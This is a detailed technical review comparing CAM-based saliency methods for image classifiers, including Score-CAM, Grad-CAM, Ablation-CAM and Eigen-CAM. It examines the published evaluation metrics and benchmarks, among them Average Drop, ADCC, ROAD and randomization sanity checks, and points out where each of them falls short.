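Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on VGG-16 with 2,000 randomly chosen images from the ImageNet validation set. To compute Average Drop and Average Increase, they set half of the pixels in each heatmap to zero, so no map could keep more than half of the image.

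| Method | Average Drop (%) | Average Increase (%) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.8 | 19.6 | 0.357 | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5 | 18.9 | 0.346 | 0.082 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5 | 30.6 | 0.386 | 0.077 |

Score-CAM has the best value in every column, but its lead varies considerably. Its Average Drop is a third lower than Grad-CAM's, its deletion score is 13 percent lower and its insertion score is 8 percent higher.

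Desai and Ramaswamy reported a smaller gain for Ablation-CAM. On VGG-16, its Average Drop was 41.5 percent, against 45.2 percent for Grad-CAM. On Inception-v3, the two methods nearly tied at 23.9 and 24.2 percent, as expected for a network with a linear head.

Score-CAM's biggest lead over Grad-CAM is on tests that closely resemble the method. Score-CAM sets its weights by masking the picture with single feature maps, and Average Drop masks it with the finished heatmap. Both fade pixels with low values to the same average colour. Wang and colleagues describe Average Drop and Average Increase, which were introduced with Grad-CAM++, as similar in concept to their Increase of Confidence.

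Average Drop is a partly circular test of Score-CAM, because both depend on how the network responds to masked images. If the network recognises cats unusually well in pictures that fade to grey around an oval, Score-CAM will give more weight to channels with oval masks, and the resulting heatmap will score better on Average Drop. This happens even though the network never sees such pictures in normal use. Grad-CAM doesn't use masked images to compute its weights, so it can't gain the same advantage.

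The circularity is only partial, because Score-CAM scores each channel's mask separately and never tests the combined heatmap. The insertion and deletion tests also differ more from Score-CAM's own procedure, since they add or remove pixels completely, a few at a time. Score-CAM's modest leads on these tests are probably better evidence for it than its large lead in Average Drop.

### A heatmap that marks everything

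Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed that an uninformative heatmap can get a good Average Drop. They built a "Fake-CAM" whose heatmap is 1 at every pixel except the top left one, which is 0. Multiplying a picture by this map changes only that pixel, so the class probability hardly moves. On all 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15 percent with VGG-16 and 0.38 percent with ResNet-50. Score-CAM, the best of the real methods, had 26.13 and 8.61 percent.

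Fake-CAM, which alters only one corner pixel, had an Average Increase of 45.51 percent on VGG-16 and 47.54 percent on ResNet-50. The alteration shifts the probability by a tiny amount, upwards about as often as downwards, and Average Increase counts only the direction of the shift. A meaningless change therefore produces a value near 50 percent. Score-CAM's 46 percent on ResNet-50 may reflect well-chosen regions, but that score alone is not enough to establish this.

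Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both scores for every network they tried, but their results contain two exceptions. Score-CAM had a higher Average Increase than Fake-CAM on ResNet-101 (47.93 percent against 43.98 percent) and on the related ResNeXt-101 (47.70 percent against 42.43 percent).

Deletion clearly separates Fake-CAM from the real methods. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 32.87 (on a scale of 0 to 100), much worse than the real methods' 8.82 to 11.59. Insertion is less reliable. Fake-CAM scored 35.70 on the same network, better than Grad-CAM's 19.56, even though nearly all of its pixels are tied and so their order is arbitrary.

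As a remedy, Poppi and colleagues proposed a composite score called ADCC, which combines Average Drop with two other quantities. Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap of the original picture and the heatmap that the same method gives for the masked picture, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is the average heat over all pixels, so a map that marks everything has a complexity of 1. With all three quantities on a scale from 0 to 1,

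ADCC = 3 / ( 1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop) )

This is a harmonic mean, which a single bad component pulls down sharply. Components of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.6 but a harmonic mean of 0.24. Fake-CAM has perfect Coherency and almost no Average Drop, but its Complexity is close to 1, so its ADCC is practically zero. The real methods scored as follows, in percent:

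| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.52 | 75.65 | 81.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.98 | 74.24 | 77.30 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.27 | 75.86 | 78.14 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.40 | 76.34 | 78.55 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.09 | 73.16 | 75.38 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.62 | 74.61 | 75.60 |

Score-CAM leads Grad-CAM by 28 points on VGG-16 but by only 2 on ResNet-101, and Grad-CAM leads on both ResNeXt networks. Poppi and colleagues did not test Ablation-CAM or Eigen-CAM.

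The order changes because the methods rank differently on the separate components. On ResNeXt-50, Score-CAM had a much lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM (7.20 against 28.06 percent) but a higher Complexity (46.86 against 25.57 percent). Its heatmaps left nearly twice as much of the picture visible, which must account for some of the lower drop. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight compactness gets relative to preserved probability, and ADCC weights them equally.

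Broader maps don't explain every difference in these scores, however. On VGG-16, Score-CAM's maps had a lower Complexity than those of Grad-CAM++ (20.27 against 26.33 percent), yet they preserved more of the class probability, with an Average Drop of 26.13 against 32.88 percent. So on that network Score-CAM highlighted regions that the network recognised better, at least when the rest of the image had faded to grey.

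### A uniform half-strength map

ADCC also has a loophole. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues tried three meaningless heatmaps on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. One had random values, one was a near-copy of Fake-CAM, and the third, HalfCAM, was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel of 0 and one of 1. Those two pixels keep the map from changing when software rescales its values to between 0 and 1.

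HalfCAM scored about as well as real CAM methods on both Average Drop and ADCC. Multiplying a picture by 0.5 halves its contrast, but a network can usually still recognise what is in it. Suppose the class probability falls by a tenth. The map's Complexity is 0.5, and its Coherency is 1 because the map is the same for every picture. The ADCC is then 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73, which is higher than the 0.70 that Poppi and colleagues found for Grad-CAM on ResNet-18.

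Domeniconi and colleagues recommend a different masking test, ROAD, short for "remove and debias". It removes a share k of the pixels twice, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant, and takes the difference between the two class probabilities:

ROAD = average over k of [ p(least relevant removed) − p(most relevant removed) ]

The experiments removed 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the pixels. If removing the least relevant pixels leaves probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and removing the most relevant leaves 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the averages are 0.7 and 0.25, and the ROAD score is the difference, 0.45. ROAD blends the removed pixels with their surroundings and adds a little noise instead of painting them grey, which avoids some of the artificial edges that could mislead the network.

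Subtracting one probability from the other keeps meaningless maps from scoring well. If the heat values are random, both orders remove random pixels, so the two probabilities are equal on average and the score is near zero. A uniform map also scores near zero, unless the software breaks ties in an order that affects the result.

ROAD has the limitation of insertion and deletion that only the ranking of pixels counts. Domeniconi and colleagues illustrate it by raising every value of a Grad-CAM++ heatmap to the power of one eighth. A pixel with a heat of 0.1 then has 0.75, so areas that looked cold now look hot, but the ROAD score stays at 0.71. They therefore put ROAD in the place of Average Drop in the composite:

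ARCC = 3 / ( 1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/ROAD )

For the altered heatmap, ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. ARCC is meant to range from 0 to 1, but it can fall outside that range when ROAD or Coherency is negative. Coherency can be negative because Domeniconi and colleagues define it as the plain correlation. For example, a map with a Coherency of 0.9, a Complexity of 0.2 and a ROAD of −0.3 would have an ARCC of about −3.

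### Testing the tests on shapes

To find out which score to trust, Domeniconi and colleagues made pictures with known correct heatmaps by pasting geometric shapes onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The six classes were circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty. Every shape had a random colour, size, rotation and position, and some were very small. All classes shared the same collection of backgrounds, so a network could not use the background to tell them apart, and the test pictures had different backgrounds from the training pictures. The networks could hardly have reached their accuracy of about 99 percent without using the shapes, so the true heatmap is the outline or area of the shape.

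They made heatmaps with ten methods, including Score-CAM, on the networks ResNet-18, VGG-11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network. They computed each heatmap's cosine similarity to the true map, then checked which metric's scores correlated best with these similarities. ARCC came first and Average Drop last. They repeated the test on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds from which researchers can remove single parts, such as a beak, and measure the effect. Average Drop was last again, and ARCC and ROAD roughly tied for first.

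The poor result for Average Drop is the more solid of the two findings, since it appeared on both collections. It is also easy to explain, because adding irrelevant areas to a heatmap reveals more of the picture and so rarely lowers the class probability. But Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula with the masked probability in the denominator, where other papers have the original one. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 would then count as a drop of 700 percent instead of 87.5. If their code followed the printed formula, a few such extreme values could have weakened the correlation and made the metric look worse than it is.

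ARCC ranks first on the shapes partly because the experiment compares heatmaps with the true answer by cosine similarity, which strongly favors compact maps. Suppose a shape covers 2 percent of the picture and a heatmap marks the shape and any surroundings evenly. The cosine similarity is 1 if the map marks only the shape, 0.71 if it marks twice the area, 0.45 if it marks five times the area and 0.14 if it marks the whole picture. Compactness is one of the three components of ARCC, but it is not part of ROAD. ARCC's advantage could be smaller on real photographs, where the object may fill half the frame and the background may be genuine evidence.

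A fixed blob in the centre of every picture, which none of the three meaningless maps resembles, would have perfect Coherency and low Complexity. ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject near the middle, so the blob might also get a respectable ROAD score, and hence a respectable ARCC, while ignoring the network entirely.

Domeniconi and colleagues then used ARCC to rank CAM methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. They took the heatmaps from each network's shallowest stage instead of its last layer.

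| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Score-CAM was the best method on Swin-Tiny and the worst of these four on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Scores for individual pictures have standard deviations of about 0.3, but each average covers 1,000 pictures and is uncertain by only about 0.01, so the reversal is not due to chance. The figures are a poor guide to how Score-CAM performs on the last convolutional layer, where people normally use it. Domeniconi and colleagues raised Score-CAM's ARCC on ResNet-18 from 0.37 to 0.54 by multiplying its shallow map by the maps from all deeper stages, a procedure they call RefineCAM.

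### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful recent comparison in *DD-CAM*, because they tested both Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM and grouped the networks by type of head. Their method, DD-CAM, uses a search procedure from software debugging to discard channels without changing the predicted class, until removing any one of the remaining channels would change it. It then weights the remaining channels much as Ablation-CAM does.

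The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet pictures and eight networks. Besides Average Drop and ADCC, they measured how far the class probability falls when the highlighted region is hidden; a larger fall is better. The table gives averages for each group in percent.

| Networks | Method | ADCC | Average Drop | Drop when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3) | Grad-CAM | 80.1 | 15.3 | 38.2 |
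| | Score-CAM | 79.4 | 16.5 | 35.6 |
| | Ablation-CAM | 78.0 | 19.2 | 36.3 |
| | DD-CAM | 80.9 | 13.9 | 38.7 |
| VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 | Grad-CAM | 74.4 | 19.1 | 51.2 |
| | Score-CAM | 77.4 | 16.8 | 52.2 |
| | Ablation-CAM | 75.1 | 24.1 | 54.0 |
| | DD-CAM | 78.7 | 16.1 | 54.2 |
| Vision transformers (ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16) | Grad-CAM | 17.2 | 78.5 | 11.5 |
| | Score-CAM | 81.0 | 15.3 | 20.3 |
| | Ablation-CAM | 43.9 | 56.2 | 10.6 |
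| | DD-CAM | 79.9 | 8.3 | 39.8 |

On networks with a linear head, Grad-CAM slightly outperformed both Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM on all three scores. Ablation-CAM's higher Average Drop there is probably due to its more concentrated maps, not to how well it identifies important channels. It counts each channel's strength twice, which concentrates the heat in fewer places, and its Complexity was 22.0 percent against Grad-CAM's 25.2. A more concentrated map hides more of the picture, which worsens Average Drop.

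On the VGG networks, Ablation-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM when only the highlighted region stayed visible, with a drop of 24.1 percent against 19.1, but better when that region was hidden. Desai and Ramaswamy found the opposite of the first result on VGG-16. The better score with the region hidden makes some sense, because Ablation-CAM weights channels by the effect of removing them.

The vision transformers produced by far the largest differences. Score-CAM's ADCC was nearly five times that of Grad-CAM, which fits Cai's results for networks with self-attention. But Khadka and colleagues did not test random channel weights, which Cai used as a control, or a plain average of the feature maps, which a Score-CAM map can closely resemble. The result therefore shows that Grad-CAM fails on these networks, but not that Score-CAM's weights are informative.

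Ablation-CAM's weak result on the transformers may be partly due to the software. Khadka and colleagues took the rival methods from the pytorch-grad-cam library, whose general ablation code inserts very large negative values in layers that have negative activations. If the library's code for transformers does the same, those values could have distorted Ablation-CAM's weights.

*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) compared Score-CAM with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and six datasets, four of which consist of photographs of plants and plant diseases. Score-CAM had the lower Average Drop on five of the six. On ImageNet, it was better on Average Drop (20.13 percent against Grad-CAM's 26.32) and insertion (64.90 against 61.19), but worse on deletion (21.13 against 18.23). It had the better deletion score on the other five datasets. On PlantVillage, a collection of leaf photographs,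 its deletion score was far better (47.17 against 65.95), but its insertion score was slightly worse.

Fusion-CAM merges the two methods' heatmaps, and its design is even closer to Average Drop than Score-CAM's is. To weight each heatmap, it multiplies the picture by the finished heatmap, measures the class probability of the result, and subtracts the class probability of a black picture. Average Drop is based on the same measurement, made on the same picture with the same network. As expected, Fusion-CAM had the best Average Drop and Average Increase on all six datasets, but its deletion score on ImageNet, 19.26, was worse than plain Grad-CAM's.

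A preliminary experiment by Dekdegue and colleagues also suggests that a map's breadth influences its score. Adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps together without weights gave an Average Drop of 17.96 percent on ImageNet, lower than for either map alone. The sum is high wherever either map is high, so it probably leaves more of the image visible.

*CASE* (2025), which also introduces a new CAM method, is unusual in testing whether the differences between methods are statistically significant. The test removes the pixels with the highest values in the map and measures the fall in the probability of the predicted class, where a larger fall is better. On ResNet and DenseNet, no method differed significantly from CASE. On VGG, Score-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM did significantly better than CASE. Score-CAM stood out on VGG but not on ResNet, which agrees with the results of Poppi and colleagues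 and of Khadka and colleagues. The fall varied widely between pictures. Grad-CAM's average fall was between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four networks, with standard deviations between 0.22 and 0.28.

### Eigen-CAM and pixel flipping

Eigen-CAM appears in few masking comparisons. The clearest figures come from Arrighi and colleagues, who measured pixel flipping, essentially the deletion test, on their conventional and contrastive networks. The scores are averages over five training runs, and lower is better.

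| Dataset and training | Grad-CAM | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, conventional | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR10, supervised contrastive loss | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR10, triplet loss | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet subset, conventional | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet subset, supervised contrastive loss | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet subset, triplet loss | 0.19 | 0.22 |

For the conventionally trained networks, Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM differ by 0.01, about as much as the scores vary between training runs. Eigen-CAM therefore does almost as well as Grad-CAM at finding pixels whose removal lowers the class score, even though it doesn't use that score. However, Arrighi and colleagues ran Grad-CAM only for the predicted class, which is the easiest case for a method that ignores classes. A test on the second most likely class in pictures with two objects would be much harder for Eigen-CAM.

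Changing how the network was trained affected the scores more than changing the CAM method. On CIFAR10, both methods' scores improved by 0.10 with the supervised contrastive loss. Arrighi and colleagues caution that the heatmaps did not necessarily become more faithful. Contrastive networks may respond more reliably to damaged pictures, which could improve the scores even if the heatmaps were no better. Pixel-flipping scores depend on both the quality of the heatmap and the network's behaviour on damaged pictures, so comparing them across networks mixes the two.

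### One method, many scores

The published values for the same method often differ more between papers than between methods. Here are the Average Drops of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM on ImageNet, in percent:

| Source | Network | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | VGG-16 | 47.8 | 31.5 |
| Poppi and colleagues | VGG-16 | 66.4 | 26.1 |
| Khadka and colleagues | three VGG networks | 19.1 | 16.8 |
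| Poppi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 33.0 | 8.6 |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 26.3 | 20.1 |
| Khadka and colleagues | three networks with linear heads | 15.3 | 16.5 |

Score-CAM's lead on VGG networks ranges from 2 to 40 points. Chance can't explain this range, because the average over 2,000 pictures would be uncertain by less than one point even if the drop varied between pictures with a standard deviation of 40 points. Wang and colleagues zeroed half of each heatmap, which accounts for some of the spread. Other likely causes are differences in the target layer, in whether the heatmap was computed for the predicted or the correct class, and in whether each method used logits or probabilities internally.

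Composite scores add another source of disagreement. Poppi and colleagues report an ADCC of 81.66 for Score-CAM on VGG-16, which is exactly the harmonic mean of the three components after each is averaged over the whole dataset. Computing ADCC for each picture and then averaging, as the formula suggests, gives the same value or a lower one. Eshghi and colleagues call the evaluation of CAM methods fragmented, and in their review compare numbers only where papers share a protocol or label it clearly.

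XGrad-CAM can be used to check how far to trust the differences within a single paper. On a ResNet with the target layer directly before the pooling layer, it produces the same heatmap as Grad-CAM, so Poppi and colleagues left it out of their ResNet tests. Dekdegue and colleagues nevertheless report an Average Drop of 22.53 percent for XGrad-CAM and 26.32 percent for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and 9.33 percent and 26.42 percent on PlantVillage.

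Score-CAM's lead on ImageNet is 6.2 points over one version of the gradient method but only 2.4 points over the other. The two versions may differ because one used an earlier layer, or because of the software. In Khadka and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM have almost identical Average Drop for networks with linear heads, as they should. But their Average Increase is 42.0 percent for Grad-CAM and 37.4 percent for XGrad-CAM, a bigger gap than the one between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM.

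Most of these comparisons come from papers that introduce a new method, and the new method usually wins. DD-CAM came first in 15 of 18 evaluations, and *Fusion-CAM* reports the best Average Drop on every dataset. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, which introduces the gradient-based method ADAPT-CAM, reports results competitive with or better than those of established methods. The ranking of the older methods against each other is less exposed to this bias, because the researchers had little reason to favour Grad-CAM over Score-CAM or the reverse. Poppi and colleagues were promoting a metric rather than a CAM method, and Arrighi and colleagues were mainly interested in how to train networks.

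## Tests with a known answer or an altered model

Masking tests have no correct heatmap for comparison, because nobody knows which parts of an ordinary photograph the network used. Researchers can create a known answer by preventing part of the image from affecting the class score, or by putting the evidence in the image themselves. They can also scramble the network's weights and check that the heatmap changes. Eigen-CAM does much worse on these tests than on pixel flipping.

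### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network whose class scores cannot depend on the bottom 24 percent of the image. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, which left a target layer of 256 maps of 14 by 14 positions. The next layer is fully connected and has separate weights for every position of every map. They held its weights for the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training.

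The head therefore does not use 64 percent of each map. A smaller share of the picture is blocked, because each position in a late layer depends on a wide area of the picture, so pixels in the middle still influence the top five rows of the map. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows cannot affect the class score. The network still classifies reasonably well: its top answer was right for 66.5 percent of the ImageNet validation pictures, against 71.5 percent for the same network without the block.

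The test pictures show two animals of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the blocked part. There are two sets of 100. For STACK-MIX, Taimeskhanov and colleagues joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. For STACK-GEN, they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal stacked on another, then cropped the result so that one of them lay mostly in the blocked region. No heat in that region can be correct. They measured it as

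μ = ‖heat in the bottom 54 rows‖ / ‖heat in the whole map‖

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squares. The table gives the averages times 100, with the spread over pictures.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
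| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

A map with the same heat everywhere would score about 49, because the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Taking the square root makes the scores look larger than the shares of squared heat they represent. A score of 19.9 means that the blocked region holds about 4 percent of the squared heat. If each region were evenly lit, the blocked one would be a little over a third as bright as the rest. Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM therefore mostly highlight the part of the image that can affect the network's output, but all three also put visible heat on an animal that had no effect on it.

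These three rank in the same order on both sets, but the gaps are small. If the spreads are standard deviations, an average over 100 pictures is uncertain by roughly 1.0 to 1.3 points, so the 1.1-point gap between Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM on STACK-MIX could easily be chance. The lead of both over Grad-CAM may also be chance.

Unlike the other methods, Eigen-CAM scores about what a uniform map would get on STACK-MIX, and it does worse on STACK-GEN. This is expected from its design, because the blocked region contains an animal, the filters respond to it, and Eigen-CAM ignores what the head does with that response. The scores vary widely, probably because the upper animal dominates in some pictures and the lower one in others.

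Opti-CAM's result is relevant to the masking experiments because the method searches for the channel weights that maximize the masked picture's class score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tuned it for a low Average Drop, but it still put more heat in the blocked region than any other method except Eigen-CAM. Pixels in that region don't affect the class score, so a search for a high masked score doesn't penalize a map for including them.

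HiResCAM gets a perfect zero on this test, but its map is blank in all nine blocked rows of the target layer. After enlargement, those rows cover 61 percent of the picture, and more than half of that area can still influence the model's score. This mismatch also helps the other methods, because the test counts only heat in the bottom 54 pixel rows and misses heat higher up, on map positions that the head also ignores.

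### One weight for the whole map

The heat in the blocked region comes from multiplying an entire feature map by a single number. If the whisker map has the values 0, 4, 0 and 2 and the head halves the sum of the first two, the logit is 2, all of it from the second position. The gradients are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.25 and multiplies every value by that average, which gives 0, 1, 0 and 0.5. The whiskers at the fourth position, which the head doesn't use, therefore get half the peak heat. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and gets 0, 2, 0 and 0.

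Computing the weight without gradients does not help. Removing the channel removes the whole logit, so Ablation-CAM gives the channel a weight of 1 and produces the map 0, 4, 0, 2. Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM also multiply all four positions by one positive number. Once software normalises the colours, the four maps are identical.

Weights based on class scores have an advantage when a channel is active only in the blocked region. Removing the channel leaves the logit unchanged, so Ablation-CAM gives it a weight of zero. Its Score-CAM mask shows mainly the blocked region, so the masked picture scores low, although the softmax keeps the weight above zero. Grad-CAM may give the channel a large weight, because the gradients at the visible positions need not be zero. But two animals of the same class mostly activate the same channels, which may be why the table shows so little of this advantage.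 XGrad-CAM would also give such a channel a weight of zero, and it did no better than Grad-CAM.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem, which covers only Grad-CAM and only a network before training. The network has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the highest value in each small block) and a single linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the maps are zero. All the other weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected heat at any position is at least

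((V − 20) / √V) · √(h′w′ / 16π) · (τ² / hw) · ‖m‖

The maps are h by w before pooling and h′ by w′ after it, and m is the image patch that the filters cover at that position. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, and it is the same in the blocked and visible halves.

The proof relies on the final ReLU. Each channel weight is an average of random numbers centred on zero, so the weighted sum at any active position is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average is above zero. The threshold of 20 filters comes from an inequality used in the proof, and the exact expectation is positive for any number of filters. The theorem describes an untrained network, so the experiment with the trained VGG is the stronger evidence.

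Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the restriction to one linear layer by noting that this design has dominated since ResNet. But a ResNet averages each map before the linear layer, so its head cannot use the top of a map and ignore the bottom. If the target layer comes directly before the pooling, one weight per channel is exactly right. The fault arises only when the head treats positions differently, as VGG's fully connected layers do. The gradients do seem to vary within a map in an ordinary VGG-16, since XGrad-CAM's weighted average had a much smaller sensitivity error there than Grad-CAM's plain average.

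### Grids with separate heads

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, cut off parts of the input in a ResNet as well, by changing its pooling. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99 percent confidence. For each method and setting they computed 2,000 heatmaps on VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The score of a heatmap is the share of its positive heat that falls in the right cell:

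L = heat in the target cell / heat in all four cells

A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one 1.

In the existing Grid Pointing Game, the four photographs belong to different classes and the head receives the whole grid, so heat in the wrong cell can be correct. If two cells show dogs of different breeds, the features of one dog can raise the logit for the other's breed, and a faithful map should then mark both dogs.

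Rao and colleagues designed a stricter setting, DiFull, to remove this doubt. Each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so a class score can depend on only one cell. The photographs at the top left and bottom right share a class. A method that marks everything resembling the class will highlight both, even though only one affected the score.

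Rao and colleagues published the scores only as box plots, without a number for each method. In the Grid Pointing Game, Grad-CAM did well at the last convolutional layer. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also did better at that layer than at earlier ones, but on VGG-11 they still located the right cell poorly for about half of the pictures. Replacing the gradients therefore didn't improve the results in this test. All three methods did worse in DiFull than in the Grid Pointing Game because they marked both copies of the repeated class. A map that highlighted only the two copies, and both equally, would score 0.5.

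Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same pattern on VGG-19 and ResNet-152. They also tested Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM at every layer of seven networks, and both localized poorly except near the last layer. In the earlier experiments, heatmaps from the input layer marked edges in all four cells, and the median score was below 0.25. Early feature maps respond to edges everywhere, so a single weight per map cannot pick out the edges that belong to one class.

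Methods that assess each position separately did much better in DiFull. One of them, which is equivalent to HiResCAM at the last layer, was nearly perfect in DiFull and about as good as Grad-CAM in the Grid Pointing Game. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in the score, also did well in DiFull without using gradients. Performance in this test depends on whether a method has one weight per channel or one per position.

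However, DiFull is easy to pass. The gradient for a disconnected cell is zero, so even a very noisy gradient map stays within the right cell. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can detect heat in cells that cannot affect the output but does not evaluate the heat inside the target cell.

They did not test Eigen-CAM, but its average score in the Grid Pointing Game follows from its definition. Eigen-CAM produces the same map for all four classes, and the shares of heat in the four cells add up to 1, so its average over the four classes is exactly 0.25 for any pictures, unless the map is blank.

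### Planted evidence

Researchers can build pictures in which they know where the evidence is, instead of blocking part of the picture. Domeniconi and colleagues did this with geometric shapes and included Score-CAM among the methods they ran. *CAMBENCH-QR* (Chakraborty, Dasgupta and Chaurasia, 2025) uses QR codes, which have square "finder" patterns in three corners and "timing" lines between them, and provides exact masks for these parts.

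Chakraborty and colleagues compared Eigen-Grad-CAM with LayerCAM and XGrad-CAM. Eigen-Grad-CAM is the closest method they tested to Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM, none of which they ran. On a ResNet-50 with a newly trained linear classifier, Eigen-Grad-CAM put 0.4 percent of its heat outside the code, compared with 1.1 percent for LayerCAM and 6.1 percent for XGrad-CAM.

To test how well each map predicted the network's behaviour, Chakraborty and colleagues covered the finder patterns and correlated the fall in the QR logit with the share of heat on those patterns. XGrad-CAM leaked most but had the highest rank correlation at 0.224, ahead of Eigen-Grad-CAM at 0.206 and LayerCAM at 0.180. After they fine-tuned the last block of the network, the correlations rose to 0.268 for XGrad-CAM and about 0.33 for the other two, which is still not strong.

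Exact masks show where the parts of a QR code are, but not which parts the classifier relied on. For example, the pictures without a QR code include checkerboards, and a network might distinguish QR codes from these by the irregular texture in the middle of the code. A map that marked the corners would then look neat but be wrong about what the network used.

A planted mark can also show up in a heatmap merely because it stands out. *Feature salience* (2026) compares models trained on pictures with a watermark linked to the label, with a watermark not linked to the label, and with no watermark. The watermark was highly visible in the heatmaps in all three cases. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. None of the five methods tested was a CAM method, but Eigen-CAM could make the same error, since a high-contrast mark can cause strong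 activity in a layer without affecting any class score.

### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of this kind, called cascading randomization, which randomizes the layers one after another, from last to first, and compares the heatmap with the original after each step. Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method that produces crisp outlines of objects, stayed the same however much of the network was random.

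*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, tested Grad-CAM on 40 pictures of apple leaves by randomizing parts of the model. Randomizing only the classifier lowered the rank correlation with the original map to 0.39. Extending the randomization to the middle and early layers lowered it to between 0.15 and 0.18.

Wang and colleagues report that Score-CAM passes the test, as do Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Their evidence is a row of example heatmaps for each method, without similarity scores.

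Measurements would be useful here, because Score-CAM's formula suggests that the result depends on whether it uses probabilities or logits. An untrained head typically gives each of ImageNet's thousand classes a probability of around 0.001, whatever the mask shows. The heatmap then becomes a plain average of the feature maps, but with probabilities it was already close to that average. In the example with whisker, fur and spoke maps, making the softmax weights equal changes the heat at the four positions from 0.68, 2.51, 0.58 and 1.19 to 1, 2, 0.67 and 1. The correlation between the two heatmaps is 0.97.

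A Score-CAM map made from probabilities could therefore look almost the same after the head is fully randomized, and change substantially only when the randomization reaches the convolutional layers. Englebert and colleagues saw a similar sequence when they tested their method, Poly-CAM, on VGG-16. Differences between classes disappeared soon after they randomized the first classifier layer, while other features of the maps faded gradually as the randomization went deeper.

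Eigen-CAM doesn't use the head to calculate its map, so randomizing the head leaves the map identical, with a correlation of exactly 1. No experiment is needed to show this. The map can change only once the randomization reaches the target layer.

Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, because a map of pure noise, redrawn each time, would also pass perfectly. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that uncorrelated random maps minimise the expected score on SSIM, a standard measure of the similarity of two images. This helps to explain why some noisy gradient methods get the best results. The test therefore cannot rank methods, because a low similarity may come from the randomized weights or from noise in the map.

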